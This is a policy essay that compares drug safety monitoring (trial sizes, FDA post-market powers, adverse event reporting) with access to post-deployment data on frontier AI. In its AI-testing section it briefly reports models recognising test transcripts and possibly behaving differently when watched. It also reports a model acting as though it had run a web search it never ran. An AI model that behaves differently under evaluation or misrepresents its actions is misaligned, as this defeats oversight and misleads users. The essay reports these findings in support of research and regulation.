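# Mandated access to post-deployment data: what drug safety monitoring shows for frontier AI

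## Safety data after release: what they are and who holds them

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines, mostly after they go on sale. It exists because the trials a company runs before approval are too small and too short to find every harm, and their participants often differ from the people who later take the drug. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore monitor a medicine for as long as doctors prescribe it. Most of the data they need are initially held by manufacturers, hospitals, insurers or firms that sell prescription statistics.

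Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, test each model before release and learn much more once millions of people use it. Most of what they learn stays with them, out of reach of policymakers and the public, according to *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

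### Why trials miss harms

Few people take a new medicine before it is approved. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) uses public files on 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023 to count everyone who had received at least one dose before approval. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. About half of all the medicines had been given to fewer than 1,000 people.

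A 1994 international guideline recommends more than that for drugs taken long-term for non-life-threatening diseases: at least 1,000 people in total, with 300 followed for six months and 100 for a year. Bouwman and colleagues point out that it gives no reasoning for these thresholds. Only 54% of the ordinary medicines for chronic use demonstrably met the six-month standard, though the files for another 37% gave no six-month figure. The median for ordinary medicines has barely changed from the 1,708 people that Duijnhoven and colleagues' *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* reported for 2000–2010. Orphan medicines have grown from a fifth of approvals to more than a third, which probably helps explain why the overall median fell from about 1,900 people in 2011 to below 900 in most years since 2017.

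A short calculation shows how common a harm can be and still be missed by a trial of a given size. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a proportion *p* of the people who take it. The chance that none of *n* people develops liver failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

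If no case of a harm appears among 3,000 people, the true rate may still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If five million people then took the drug, there could be up to about 5,000 cases of a harm that the trials never showed. The upper limit is about 1 in 600 for the median ordinary medicine in the European count and about 1 in 110 for the median orphan medicine.

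Even this overstates what the trial can show. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of a development programme that follows 6,000 patients for six months each, or 3,000 person-years, without a case of liver failure. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 case per 1,000 person-years. But if the normal rate is 1 per 100,000 person-years, the trial has ruled out only increases of more than a hundredfold. A drug that multiplied the risk by fifty would still have about a one in five chance of producing no cases in the trial.

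The rule also assumes that the investigators would have noticed a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" in a trial report to check how hard and for how long the investigators looked. The rule further assumes that trial patients resemble later users, although trials commonly exclude some of the people most at risk. Thalidomide, the sedative that damaged babies whose mothers took it in pregnancy, is the famous case of a harm that emerged after a drug went on sale. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attack, posed a different problem because heart attacks are common anyway, so investigators had to determine whether users were having more of them than expected.

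### The same limit in AI testing

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. By the rule of three, if a model shows no failures on 1,000 test queries, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000. At a billion queries a day, that would mean up to three million failures daily, assuming the test queries resemble the real ones.

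Larger tests before release catch more failures but can still miss very rare ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Graders then counted the misbehaviour. The team notes that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%). After release, with a sample of about 700,000 real conversations, they could reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least once in about 35,000 conversations.

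Testing a language model before release has two further difficulties that drug trials mostly lack. First, a model may behave differently if it can recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every conventional test as tests, against about 5% of real conversations. Second, developers adjust the instructions and settings around a model while people are using it, whereas a drug stays the same after the regulator approves it. For many kinds of misbehaviour, rates varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next.

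None of this makes testing before release hopeless. Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 and came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse forecasts. The OpenAI team correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would rise or fall in 84% of the cases where its rate changed substantially. (Their worst miss concerned a model that used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2.)

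Predictions of how a new model would behave were off by a factor of 1.75 on average when they were based on OpenAI's own recent conversations, and by 2.44 when they were based on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The best evidence for these predictions is a record of how people used the previous model, which Williams and colleagues describe as "available only to AI developers". Outsiders who cannot see post-release data are therefore worse at pre-release testing too.

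### Four kinds of data

A patient develops jaundice three weeks after starting a new drug. The jaundice is an adverse event, which is any harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. If the patient's doctor writes to the regulator or the manufacturer, the letter is a spontaneous report, which is a report of one suspected harm from a clinician, patient or company that noticed it. If such reports accumulate, they may amount to a signal, which is evidence strong enough to justify investigating a possible new link between a product and a harm.

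Reports of harm are the first kind of data, and they are hard to interpret on their own. Forty reports of jaundice are more worrying if 10,000 people took the drug than if 10 million did. Analysts therefore also need usage data, which cover how many people used a product, how much they used and for what. They usually divide the number of reports by an estimate of use based on sales or prescriptions. Hammad and colleagues call the result a rough proxy, because many people never report harm and sales are an imperfect guide to who took what.

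Individual records, such as a patient's prescriptions, diagnoses and test results, include people about whom nobody sent a report. They allow active surveillance, which is a planned search for harms among a known group of users. Finally, the company has its own analyses: reviews of whether the drug caused a reported harm, re-examinations of old trials, and internal estimates of risk. Outsiders may not know that these analyses exist.

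AI has a version of each of these kinds of data. The closest equivalent of an adverse event is an incident, in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. Each law defines "incident" differently, and some definitions require more proof of causation than drug safety does. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Much of the remaining data comes from telemetry, the data a developer records about a deployed system, such as conversation logs and usage counts.

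| Kind of data | Usual holder in medicine | Usual holder in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of harm | Manufacturers and regulators | Developers and application makers; public databases gather cases from the press and volunteers |
| Usage data | Pharmacies, insurers and data firms; manufacturers know their own sales | Whoever runs the model, often the developer |
| Individual records | Doctors, hospitals and insurers | Whoever runs the model, and the application maker |
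| The company's own analyses | The manufacturer, and the regulator after submission | The developer |

The right-hand column simplifies a supply chain that Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) describe in more detail in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, runs them and makes the application, so it can see nearly all the data. When the language-learning company Duolingo builds a product on an OpenAI model, both companies handle the data, and Duolingo expects OpenAI to respect its customers' privacy. Mistral, a French developer, has had Microsoft run one of its models. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and there may be no central record.

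The table also shows that a drug manufacturer does not hold its customers' medical records, so if it is slow to investigate a signal, a regulator or university can go to hospitals and insurers instead. With a product like ChatGPT, the company that controls the suspected cause of harm also holds the main evidence about it, and outside investigators often have nowhere else to look. But the developer's records are less complete about outcomes than medical records, which can contain both a prescription and a later liver failure. A conversation log contains the advice but usually not what happened to the person who followed it.

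Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily published some of this data as anonymised usage statistics, but disclosure is limited overall, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They also mention incident databases that rely on voluntary contributions.

### Being told, asking and inspecting

An overseer here means a regulator, or an independent assessor with a recognised right of access, who checks a company's product. An overseer's "access" to safety data can mean at least three things, some much stronger than others.

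The weakest form of access is a reporting duty, which requires a company to send the overseer certain information when certain things happen, usually within a set time of a specified event. For example, manufacturers must report to the FDA's main database of adverse events, while doctors and patients may do so voluntarily, according to a survey of American reporting systems in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues. Under such a duty, the company tells the overseer only what it noticed and judged reportable. Sometimes the overseer is also told after someone else. Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must notify the system's provider of a serious incident before it notifies the authorities. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, proposes notifying both at the same time.

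An overseer has more power when it can choose the question and the company has to answer. In drug regulation, the clearest example is the post-marketing requirement, a study that a regulator orders a company to carry out after approval. For AI, Stein and colleagues suggest borrowing from a 2017 British law that lets the national statistics office compel businesses to supply specific data. They also note that officials have to know enough to ask for the right data or analysis.

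An overseer who can inspect has access to the underlying records and analyzes them independently. The data can stay with their holders. In a distributed query, the overseer sends an analysis to each data holder, which runs it and returns only summary results. Inspection is the only form of access that can reveal what a company failed to notice or left out, and it is also the most expensive. Gailmard and colleagues compare the 2024 budget of the US government's AI safety institute, $10 million, with a single $4 billion investment in Anthropic. Ziosi and colleagues report that deeper access for outsiders also raises worries about theft and misuse.

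A panel of independent experts can alert the EU's AI Office to a dangerous general-purpose model, and the alert may lead to an evaluation and a request for access to the model. However, testing a model is different from inspecting records of what it has recently done.

### Two meanings of "proprietary"

Companies often describe safety data as proprietary. This can mean that the data are legally a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It can also mean just that only the company has access to the data.

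Whether data are legally secret is a separate question from who holds them. An unpublished study in the FDA's files may be a trade secret even though the regulator can read every page. Conversation logs may contain a great deal that no court would call a trade secret, including the users' own messages, but outsiders still cannot read them because they are on the company's servers. A ruling that some data are not secret therefore achieves little if nobody has to hand them over. If companies must give data to a regulator that has to keep them confidential, doctors and researchers may learn nothing from them, and Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality of this kind can set commercial interests against public safety.

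Both senses apply in AI. Gailmard and colleagues describe an industry that uses trade secrecy to withhold information regulators may need. Stein and colleagues observe that companies keep figures on AI use private by default, because a breakdown by industry or region could show competitors where the market opportunities are. User privacy is a separate and serious reason to restrict access, but it protects the users and doesn't give the company ownership of the data.

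### Before or after

Much of this information begins as logs that a company keeps to run its service. The company only later comes to see them as something to sell, train on, or defend in court. Does it matter whether the law sets an overseer's access before or after companies start treating the data as their own?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, draws on the history of the internet to argue that early choices about governance create lasting path dependence. The argument plausibly applies to data access. A duty to provide access that exists from the start is a condition of entering the market, but if it is imposed ten years later, companies will have built contracts, prices and legal claims around exclusive control of the data and can be expected to fight it.

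One argument against legislating early is that legislatures have overridden settled interests before, typically after a disaster. Another is that an early rule may demand the wrong things, because nobody yet knows what the harms look like. This second worry is part of why Gailmard and colleagues want mandatory AI reporting to begin with a narrow set of severe events and to change as evidence comes in. The two positions may be compatible, since a law could establish the right of access early and leave the list of data open. Whether that would work is partly an empirical question. Medicine offers a near comparison, because regulators gained access to different kinds of drug safety data decades apart, and some kinds had become commercial products first.

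## When drug regulators gained the right to post-market data

A drug regulator has the most bargaining power just before it approves a drug, and much less once the drug is on sale. A company cannot sell a new drug until the regulator approves it, and it loses sales every month it waits. If the regulator asks for another study, or for a promise to run one later, the company has a strong reason to agree. After approval, the drug stays on the market unless the regulator acts. To do so, the regulator must assemble evidence, give the company a hearing and answer to patients who may be doing well on the drug.

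*FDA's Monitoring of Postmarketing Study Commitments* (2006), by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, reports that the FDA made most of its requests for post-market studies before approval, "when FDA has leverage over drug applicants who are eager" to start selling. If a company then failed to run the study, the agency usually had no authority to punish it.

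If bargaining power matters this much, we would expect regulators to get access easily when it is a condition of approval, and late or on worse terms when the data holder needs nothing from them. The history broadly fits this pattern, although in most cases a disaster determined when regulators gained access.

| Disaster | What regulators gained | Time since the drug's withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide (withdrawn late 1961) | US Drug Amendments, October 1962: companies must keep and report safety records | Under 11 months |
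| Thalidomide | UK Yellow Card scheme, 1964: doctors report suspected harms | Over 2 years |
| Rofecoxib (withdrawn September 2004) | FDA Amendments Act, September 2007: power to order safety studies | 3 years |
| Rofecoxib | EU pharmacovigilance law, December 2010: similar power in Europe | 6 years |
| Rofecoxib | Full launch of Sentinel, February 2016: searches of US health records | Over 11 years |

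### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it, often for morning sickness. It had harmed roughly 10,000 babies by the time the company withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961.

The United States largely escaped the harm thalidomide caused. The American firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the drug in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, kept asking for better safety data until the firm withdrew it in March 1962. The law she worked under was weak. Companies had needed to show safety before sale since 1938, but an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time.

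Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill, which grew out of hearings on prices, was making little progress in the US Congress until news of thalidomide revived it in the summer of 1962. The resulting *Drug Amendments of 1962* required the FDA's explicit approval before a new drug could go on sale. Section 103 added duties that last as long as the approval does. The company must keep records of clinical experience and other data it receives about the drug, and report whatever the government requires by regulation or order. Officials may read, copy and verify those records at any reasonable time. A company that repeatedly or deliberately fails to keep the records or make the reports, or that refuses access, can lose its approval.

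The Act created both a reporting duty and a right of inspection, and made permission to sell depend on them. But the duties covered only information the company had "received or otherwise obtained". If a company had never studied whether its drug caused liver failure in older patients, the FDA had no study to inspect and no power under section 103 to order one.

Britain had no licensing system of this kind when thalidomide went on sale. In 1963, the government set up an expert Committee on Safety of Drugs, which had no power to withhold approval. The committee relied instead on doctors, who had no commercial stake in the drugs, and in 1964 it launched the Yellow Card scheme, asking them to report suspected reactions on prepaid yellow cards. Doctors took part voluntarily, and drug companies cooperated with the committee by agreement until the Medicines Act of 1968 put drug licensing into law.

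### Rofecoxib

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999. A large trial published in late 2000 found more heart attacks among its users than among patients on an older painkiller. The FDA could not change the drug's label on its own, so it negotiated with Merck, and the new wording on heart risk appeared only in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after another trial confirmed the danger.

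*The Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons* (2017), a case study of the FDA's health-records system, calls this the largest drug withdrawal in history and describes what followed. At hearings, members of Congress criticised the FDA for not acting sooner. In 2005 the health secretary asked the agency to expand its monitoring, and in 2006 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended wider use of health databases. Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act in September 2007.

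The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 let the FDA order safety changes to labels and impose post-marketing requirements on safety grounds. The agency may order a study to assess a known serious risk or signs of one, or to look for an unexpected serious risk when the available data suggest there could be one. It can do so at approval, or years later if new safety information appears. The company proposes a timetable, the two sides agree on it, and the company reports progress every year. If it misses a deadline without good cause, the FDA can declare the drug misbranded, which makes selling it unlawful, or seek fines. Before 2007, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Is Issuing More Postmarketing Requirements, but Challenges with Oversight Persist* (2016), the agency could compel studies in only three situations: when a company had not yet tested a drug in children, when the approval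 rested on animal data alone, and when the drug had received accelerated approval on early evidence of benefit.

Congress was much more lenient with insurers and hospitals. It told the FDA to get access to the records of 25 million people by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012, but provided no money and did not require anyone to share data. FDA staff had to persuade the record holders, who worried about patients' privacy and about giving away something valuable. After years of workshops, the agency settled on distributed queries, which leave the records with the insurers and hospitals. It also limited the system to safety questions, which helped win their consent but meant that outside researchers could make little use of it.

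The FDA announced the Sentinel Initiative in May 2008, ran a pilot called Mini-Sentinel, and launched the full system in February 2016. The launch date somewhat overstates the delay, because the project met its 2012 coverage target and the pilot was useful before the full launch. Still, the FDA had to ask insurers for data, whereas it had been able to require data from drug manufacturers since 1962.

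Europe's law is less closely tied to any single drug. The European Commission proposed it in December 2008, about a year before France took benfluorex (Mediator) off the market. Benfluorex, a diabetes drug that doctors also prescribed for weight loss, damaged heart valves. The scandal was growing by the time the EU adopted the law in December 2010. Since July 2012 the law has let regulators make a safety study a condition of a drug's authorisation, either at approval or later.

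### When the FDA could only ask

Promises of further research matter because companies seldom do it voluntarily. *Study Finds Few Voluntary Postapproval Trials for First Approved Indication* (Mezher, 2019) describes research showing that manufacturers rarely run another trial of a drug for its first FDA-approved use unless they are required to or have formally committed to it.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's 1996 report *Postmarketing Studies of Prescription Drugs* gives the best early count of how many promised studies companies finished. It covers 169 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1987 and 1993. Companies had committed to 385 studies on 90 of these drugs. All but 35 of the studies fell under the ordinary process, in which the FDA could request studies but not require them. By August 1995, companies had submitted 146 studies, or 38%. Another 150 were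 listed as in progress, though 11 of those had halted, and 35 had not begun. The FDA had released companies from 23 and did not know the status of the remaining 31.

The FDA was also part of the problem. It had recorded a decision on 40 of the 146 submitted studies, accepting 39. At least 30 of the others had been pending for between two and seven and a half years. Nobody was formally responsible for deciding whether a company had kept its promise.

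Ten years later, the auditors could not calculate a completion rate. Their 2006 report covers 2,353 commitments attached to drugs approved from 1990 to 2004, of which 91% were requests rather than legal requirements. The FDA's database gave a start date for only 6%. Of 336 annual progress reports due in 2004, 35% were missing or contained nothing about the open studies. The FDA counted 145 studies as fulfilled that year, but the auditors could determine whether they had finished on time for only 18. Three of those had, and the other 15 were about five months late on average. The FDA disputed the conclusion that it could not readily track progress but agreed to improve its database.

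The trade magazine MM+M reported in *71% of promised postmarketing commitments aren't started* (2008), citing the FDA's annual report, that companies had never started 911 open studies. The FDA classed these studies as "pending", meaning they had not begun but were not yet behind schedule. The count of open studies also excludes finished ones. The much-repeated 71% is therefore not a failure rate, although almost the same number of studies were pending a year earlier.

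### What changed after 2007

The FDA used its new power often. The 2016 audit counts 1,256 requirements imposed between the financial years 2008 and 2014, of which 657 (52%) were for studies the agency could not have ordered before the 2007 Act. Voluntary commitments also changed. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* finds that only 15% of those made for drugs approved between 2009 and 2012 were clinical studies, compared with 74% of all commitments before the Act. Most of the other commitments for these drugs concerned manufacturing quality. The FDA seems to have begun ordering the clinical work it cared about instead of asking for it.

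Completion is harder to judge because a study ordered last year is not expected to be finished yet. Comparing groups of requirements at about the same age avoids this problem.

| Studies | Checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 385 commitments for drugs approved 1987–1993 | August 1995 | 38% submitted, 10% accepted by the FDA |
| 128 requirements set in financial year 2008 | September 2014 | 45% fulfilled, 22% released |
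| 274 requirements set in 2013 | September 2019 | 43% fulfilled, 26% released |
| 316 requirements set in 2018 | September 2024 | 35% fulfilled, 24% delayed |

"Fulfilled" means that the FDA has read and accepted the final report, and "released" means that it has excused the company, usually because the study is no longer feasible or useful. The figures for 2008, 2013 and 2018 come from the FDA's annual reports, as reported by RAPS in *FDA report offers complicated picture of industry*, Physician's Weekly, and Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*. After about six years, the FDA has accepted final reports for fewer than half of the studies it ordered, and the most recent group has done worst. The pandemic probably slowed many trials in that group. The 45% acceptance rate is still far better than the 10% of the 1990s, though much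 of the improvement may come from changes in the FDA's own paperwork.

The record on older promises supports that suspicion. The 2007 Act required the FDA to review every year all studies open when it passed, and the FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* tracks 1,553 of them at its drug centre. By the end of 2024 companies had fulfilled 1,119 (72%), the FDA had released 406 (26%), and 28 remained open. But at the first review, companies had already submitted reports on 565, which were awaiting an FDA decision. Between the first and second reviews that number fell by 199, while the number fulfilled rose by 274. Much of the early progress must have come from officials working through reports they already had. Most of these studies had probably begun as voluntary promises, so an annual count sent to Congress may have had as much effect as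 the threat of fines.

That threat has been weak. By 2014 the FDA had issued one warning letter over the requirements it had set since 2008. The agency sent it to Merck in February 2012, after seven earlier messages over nearly two years. According to a headline summary in the Pink Sheet's *Post-Marketing Progress*, rodent safety studies of Merck's diabetes drug sitagliptin were 20 months late.

Independent researchers reach different totals depending on what they count. According to Mezher (2017), in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*, Steven Woloshin and colleagues examined 614 studies from 2009 and 2010 and found that after five or six years companies had completed 54% and never started 20%. The FDA disputed that these figures showed poor oversight. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*,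 reports a higher rate, published in July 2026: companies had completed 76 of 88 post-marketing trials (86%) for drugs approved between 2016 and 2023. But the FDA has set about 299 requirements a year since 2018, so those 88 trials are too narrow a selection to represent the whole. Obligations have also gone unmet in the EU, where *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* found that half of the approvals with clinical obligations had met all of them after about seven years, and only one had done so on time.

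The evidence that patients benefited is mixed. Studies ordered by the FDA do produce useful information once they finish. Of 108 requirements fulfilled in 2014, 58 led the FDA to ask for some action, including 32 changes to the safety information on labels. But the trade journal AJMC reports on an analysis of 560 drugs approved between 2001 and 2019 that found no statistically significant change in how soon the first safety action came after the Act. Time to first action is an incomplete measure, since better evidence can improve a warning without making it come earlier. The result is still disappointing, because the Act was meant to detect dangers like those of rofecoxib sooner.

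### Starting the trial before approval

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better. If it does not pursue the trial diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

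In principle, withdrawing a drug's approval is a much heavier penalty than a fine, but companies were still slow to complete the trials regulators required. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues studied 22 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2009 and 2013. By April 2017, companies had finished half of the 38 required trials (Moran, *FDA's oversight of post-approval studies of drugs granted accelerated approval in question*, 2017). The completed trials were often no more rigorous than those done before approval (The World, *New study finds after drug approvals are fast-tracked, required trials are slow*, 2017). Companies know that it is hard for regulators to withdraw a drug that very sick people are taking.

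The deadlines could be generous. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm because the drug cleared a protein from the brain, and gave the manufacturer, Biogen, nine years to complete the follow-up trial. In CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed*, Jerry Avorn of Harvard called this "unconscionable" and noted that such a trial would not count as delayed for many years. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024 and ended the trial early.

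A law Congress passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards. The FDA must specify conditions for the trial by the date of approval, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. The company then reports on progress about every 180 days, as the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* explains. The law also gives the agency a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval. Under draft guidance from January 2025, a trial is generally "under way" if it has a realistic completion date, the company's progress gives enough assurance that it will meet that date, and patients have started to enrol.

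One refusal shows the mechanism at work. In March 2024 the FDA turned down Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab for two types of the disease. According to the company, the only obstacle was enrolment in the confirmatory trials: patients had joined the part that tests doses, and the FDA wanted the confirmatory part running too. A regulator that had already approved the drug could have done little about this except send letters. The cost fell on American patients who might have wanted the drug in the meantime. (The European Commission authorised it that August.)

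It is too early to measure completion rates because these trials take years. The reform should at least remove the most common excuse, that patients won't join a trial and risk receiving the comparison treatment when any doctor can prescribe the new drug.

### Timing against its rivals

Disasters largely explain when drug laws passed, and a sceptic could argue from this that it matters little how early regulators act. Kefauver's bill was stuck until the thalidomide disaster, and the 2007 Act followed rofecoxib. By 1962 the drug industry was already large and profitable, and Congress applied the new duties to drugs already on sale. A legislature can therefore impose access late if the public is angry enough.

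Disasters are a weaker explanation of what each law contained. Congress gave officials the right to inspect manufacturers' records after thalidomide, but left insurers free to refuse requests for theirs after rofecoxib. One possible explanation is that manufacturers had less bargaining power, because they need the FDA's permission to sell and insurers don't. But insurers had also caused no disaster, and their records raised much harder privacy questions, so two episodes aren't enough to show which difference mattered.

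Accelerated approval is a better test because the regulator and the kind of company stay the same while the timing of the demand changes. Before approval, the FDA could get companies to promise almost anything, but it had trouble getting them to keep those promises afterwards, even when it could withdraw the drug. Congress responded by moving part of the obligation to before approval. For products that need permission, then, whether the regulator can still say no seems to matter more than how young the industry is.

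Some evidence also supports the worry that an early mandate fixes a poor format in place. The 1962 Act avoided this problem by leaving the list of required reports to regulation, but the problem did arise with the annual progress reports on promised studies, which Congress created in 1997. Regulations then set nine items that each report must contain, none of which told reviewers where to find the underlying study documents. When auditors recommended more informative reports in 2006, the FDA refused, saying it would need new regulations. In 2016 auditors still found reports that ranged from a few sentences to many pages, and 19% did not include the study's identifying number. In 2024 companies failed to send 13% of the reports.

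## Spontaneous reporting and the detection of signals

Studies the FDA orders are often unfinished after six years, but a doctor's report about one patient can reach the agency within days. Regulators have collected these spontaneous reports since the 1960s and now receive millions a year. The reports don't show how many people took the drug and came to no harm, so analysts have had to find ways to detect signals without that figure.

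### One report's route to the regulator

Suppose a 58-year-old woman develops liver failure three weeks after starting a new arthritis drug, and her doctor suspects the drug. In the United States, the doctor, the woman or her relatives may report this to the FDA or the manufacturer, but none of them has to.

The company does have to report harms under the binding US rule, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations). The rule requires the company that holds a drug's approval to promptly review all information it receives about harms, from any source. Any other firm named on the label as manufacturer, packer or distributor must also report urgent cases, or it can instead pass its serious cases to the approval holder within five days.

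A company needs at least four things before it can submit a report: an adverse event, a suspect medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. This minimum comes from an international guideline, which the FDA adopted as *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) put the same guideline into effect on 18 March 2026 as *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025). If a doctor's letter doesn't name the drug, the company has to try to find out what it was. A person can be identifiable without being named, and under the US rule companies must replace the patient's name with a code.

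Under the FDA's guidance, a harm that someone reports spontaneously counts as a suspected reaction even if the reporter gives no opinion about the cause. A company that blames the woman's drinking must still report her case, though the rule lets it deny that the report is an admission. Without this presumption, a manufacturer could keep cases out of the database by finding another explanation for each one. For a harm that emerges in a post-marketing study, however, the company has to send an urgent report only if it concludes that the drug may reasonably have caused the harm.

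The deadline for submitting a report depends on whether the event is serious and, in the US, whether it is unexpected. An event is serious if it kills the patient or puts them at immediate risk of death, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability, or is a birth defect. Other important medical events, such as convulsions that do not lead to a hospital stay, can qualify as serious based on medical judgment.

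"Unexpected" means the event is not in the drug's current label, even if a pharmacologist could have predicted it. An event also counts as unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than the label describes. If the label mentions only hepatitis, for example, a case of hepatic necrosis (death of liver tissue) is unexpected. Under the guidance, a death from a listed reaction is also unexpected unless the label warns that the reaction can be fatal.

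The label of the woman's drug warns only of raised liver enzymes, so her liver failure, which is serious, is also unexpected. The company therefore has 15 calendar days to report it, counted from the day it first receives the information. This time limit and the event that starts it are together called the reporting clock. If the doctor's letter arrives on 1 June, the report is due by 16 June, even if the company's doctors have not finished reviewing the case. If any of the four elements is missing, the company does not yet have a reportable case, and companies usually count from the day they have all four.

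The EU applies its 15-day deadline to all serious reactions, including those already on the label.

| Suspected reaction | US deadline for companies | EU deadline for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, not on the label | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious, on the label | Next periodic report | 15 days |
| Not serious | Next periodic report | 90 days |

In the US, periodic reports are due every three months for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. Each one includes the individual cases that did not need an urgent report, an analysis of those that did, and any action the company has taken in response, such as changing the label. Companies have 60 days after each anniversary of the approval to send the annual report, so a case of known but serious harm could take about 14 months to reach the FDA. The American approach reserves urgent reports for new kinds of harm, but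 it may be slow to reveal that a known harm has become more common. Some companies also report late or not at all.

The report should contain enough for a stranger to assess the case: the woman's age, sex and weight, her dose and dates of treatment, her other medicines, her test results and a short account of what happened. It also records whether she improved after stopping the drug and whether the problem came back if she restarted it. In a single case, these two facts are often the best evidence of whether the drug caused the problem. The company must investigate further, send any new information within 15 days of receiving it, and keep its records for ten years.

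### Coding and duplicates

Before anyone can count the cases, someone has to translate the doctor's words into standard terms. Companies and regulators use MedDRA, a medical dictionary whose five levels run from very specific terms to whole organ systems, as described in *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases*. The choice of term affects the statistics. If coders file 30 similar cases under "jaundice", "hepatitis" and "hepatic failure", an analyst who counts each term separately sees three small groups instead of one group of 30.

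Since 1 October 2026, the FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026) has required companies that submit reports through the agency's electronic gateway to use a standard that records seriousness for each event instead of for the whole case. If a patient has both a mild rash and liver failure, the rash no longer has to be recorded as serious.

The woman's case may also be reported several times, for example if her doctor writes to the company, her husband reports to the FDA, and the maker of another drug she was taking sends its own report. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, searched for duplicates by comparing the drugs, events, dates, ages, sexes and regions in each pair of reports, while allowing for a small difference such as one mistyped character. Removing the duplicates they found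 reduced the FDA's drug database from 26.3 million reports to 20.3 million. They note that such matching can discard genuine cases or leave duplicates in.

Duplicates are most misleading when there are few reports, because one patient counted three times can look like a cluster. EMA, which runs the EU's database, EudraVigilance, assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

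### The databases in 2026

| Database | Run by | Reports at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FAERS, since replaced by AEMS | FDA | 26.3 million, or 20.3 million without duplicates |
| EudraVigilance | EMA | 31.3 million, covering 17.9 million cases |
| VigiBase | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for the World Health Organization (WHO) | 42.4 million, or 39.5 million without duplicates |

These totals cannot be added together because the databases overlap. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that VigiBase, which collects reports from more than 160 countries, contains over half of the FDA's reports. Nearly two-thirds of the reports that EudraVigilance received in 2025 concerned events outside the European Economic Area. EudraVigilance also holds far more reports than cases because a case can have several follow-up reports.

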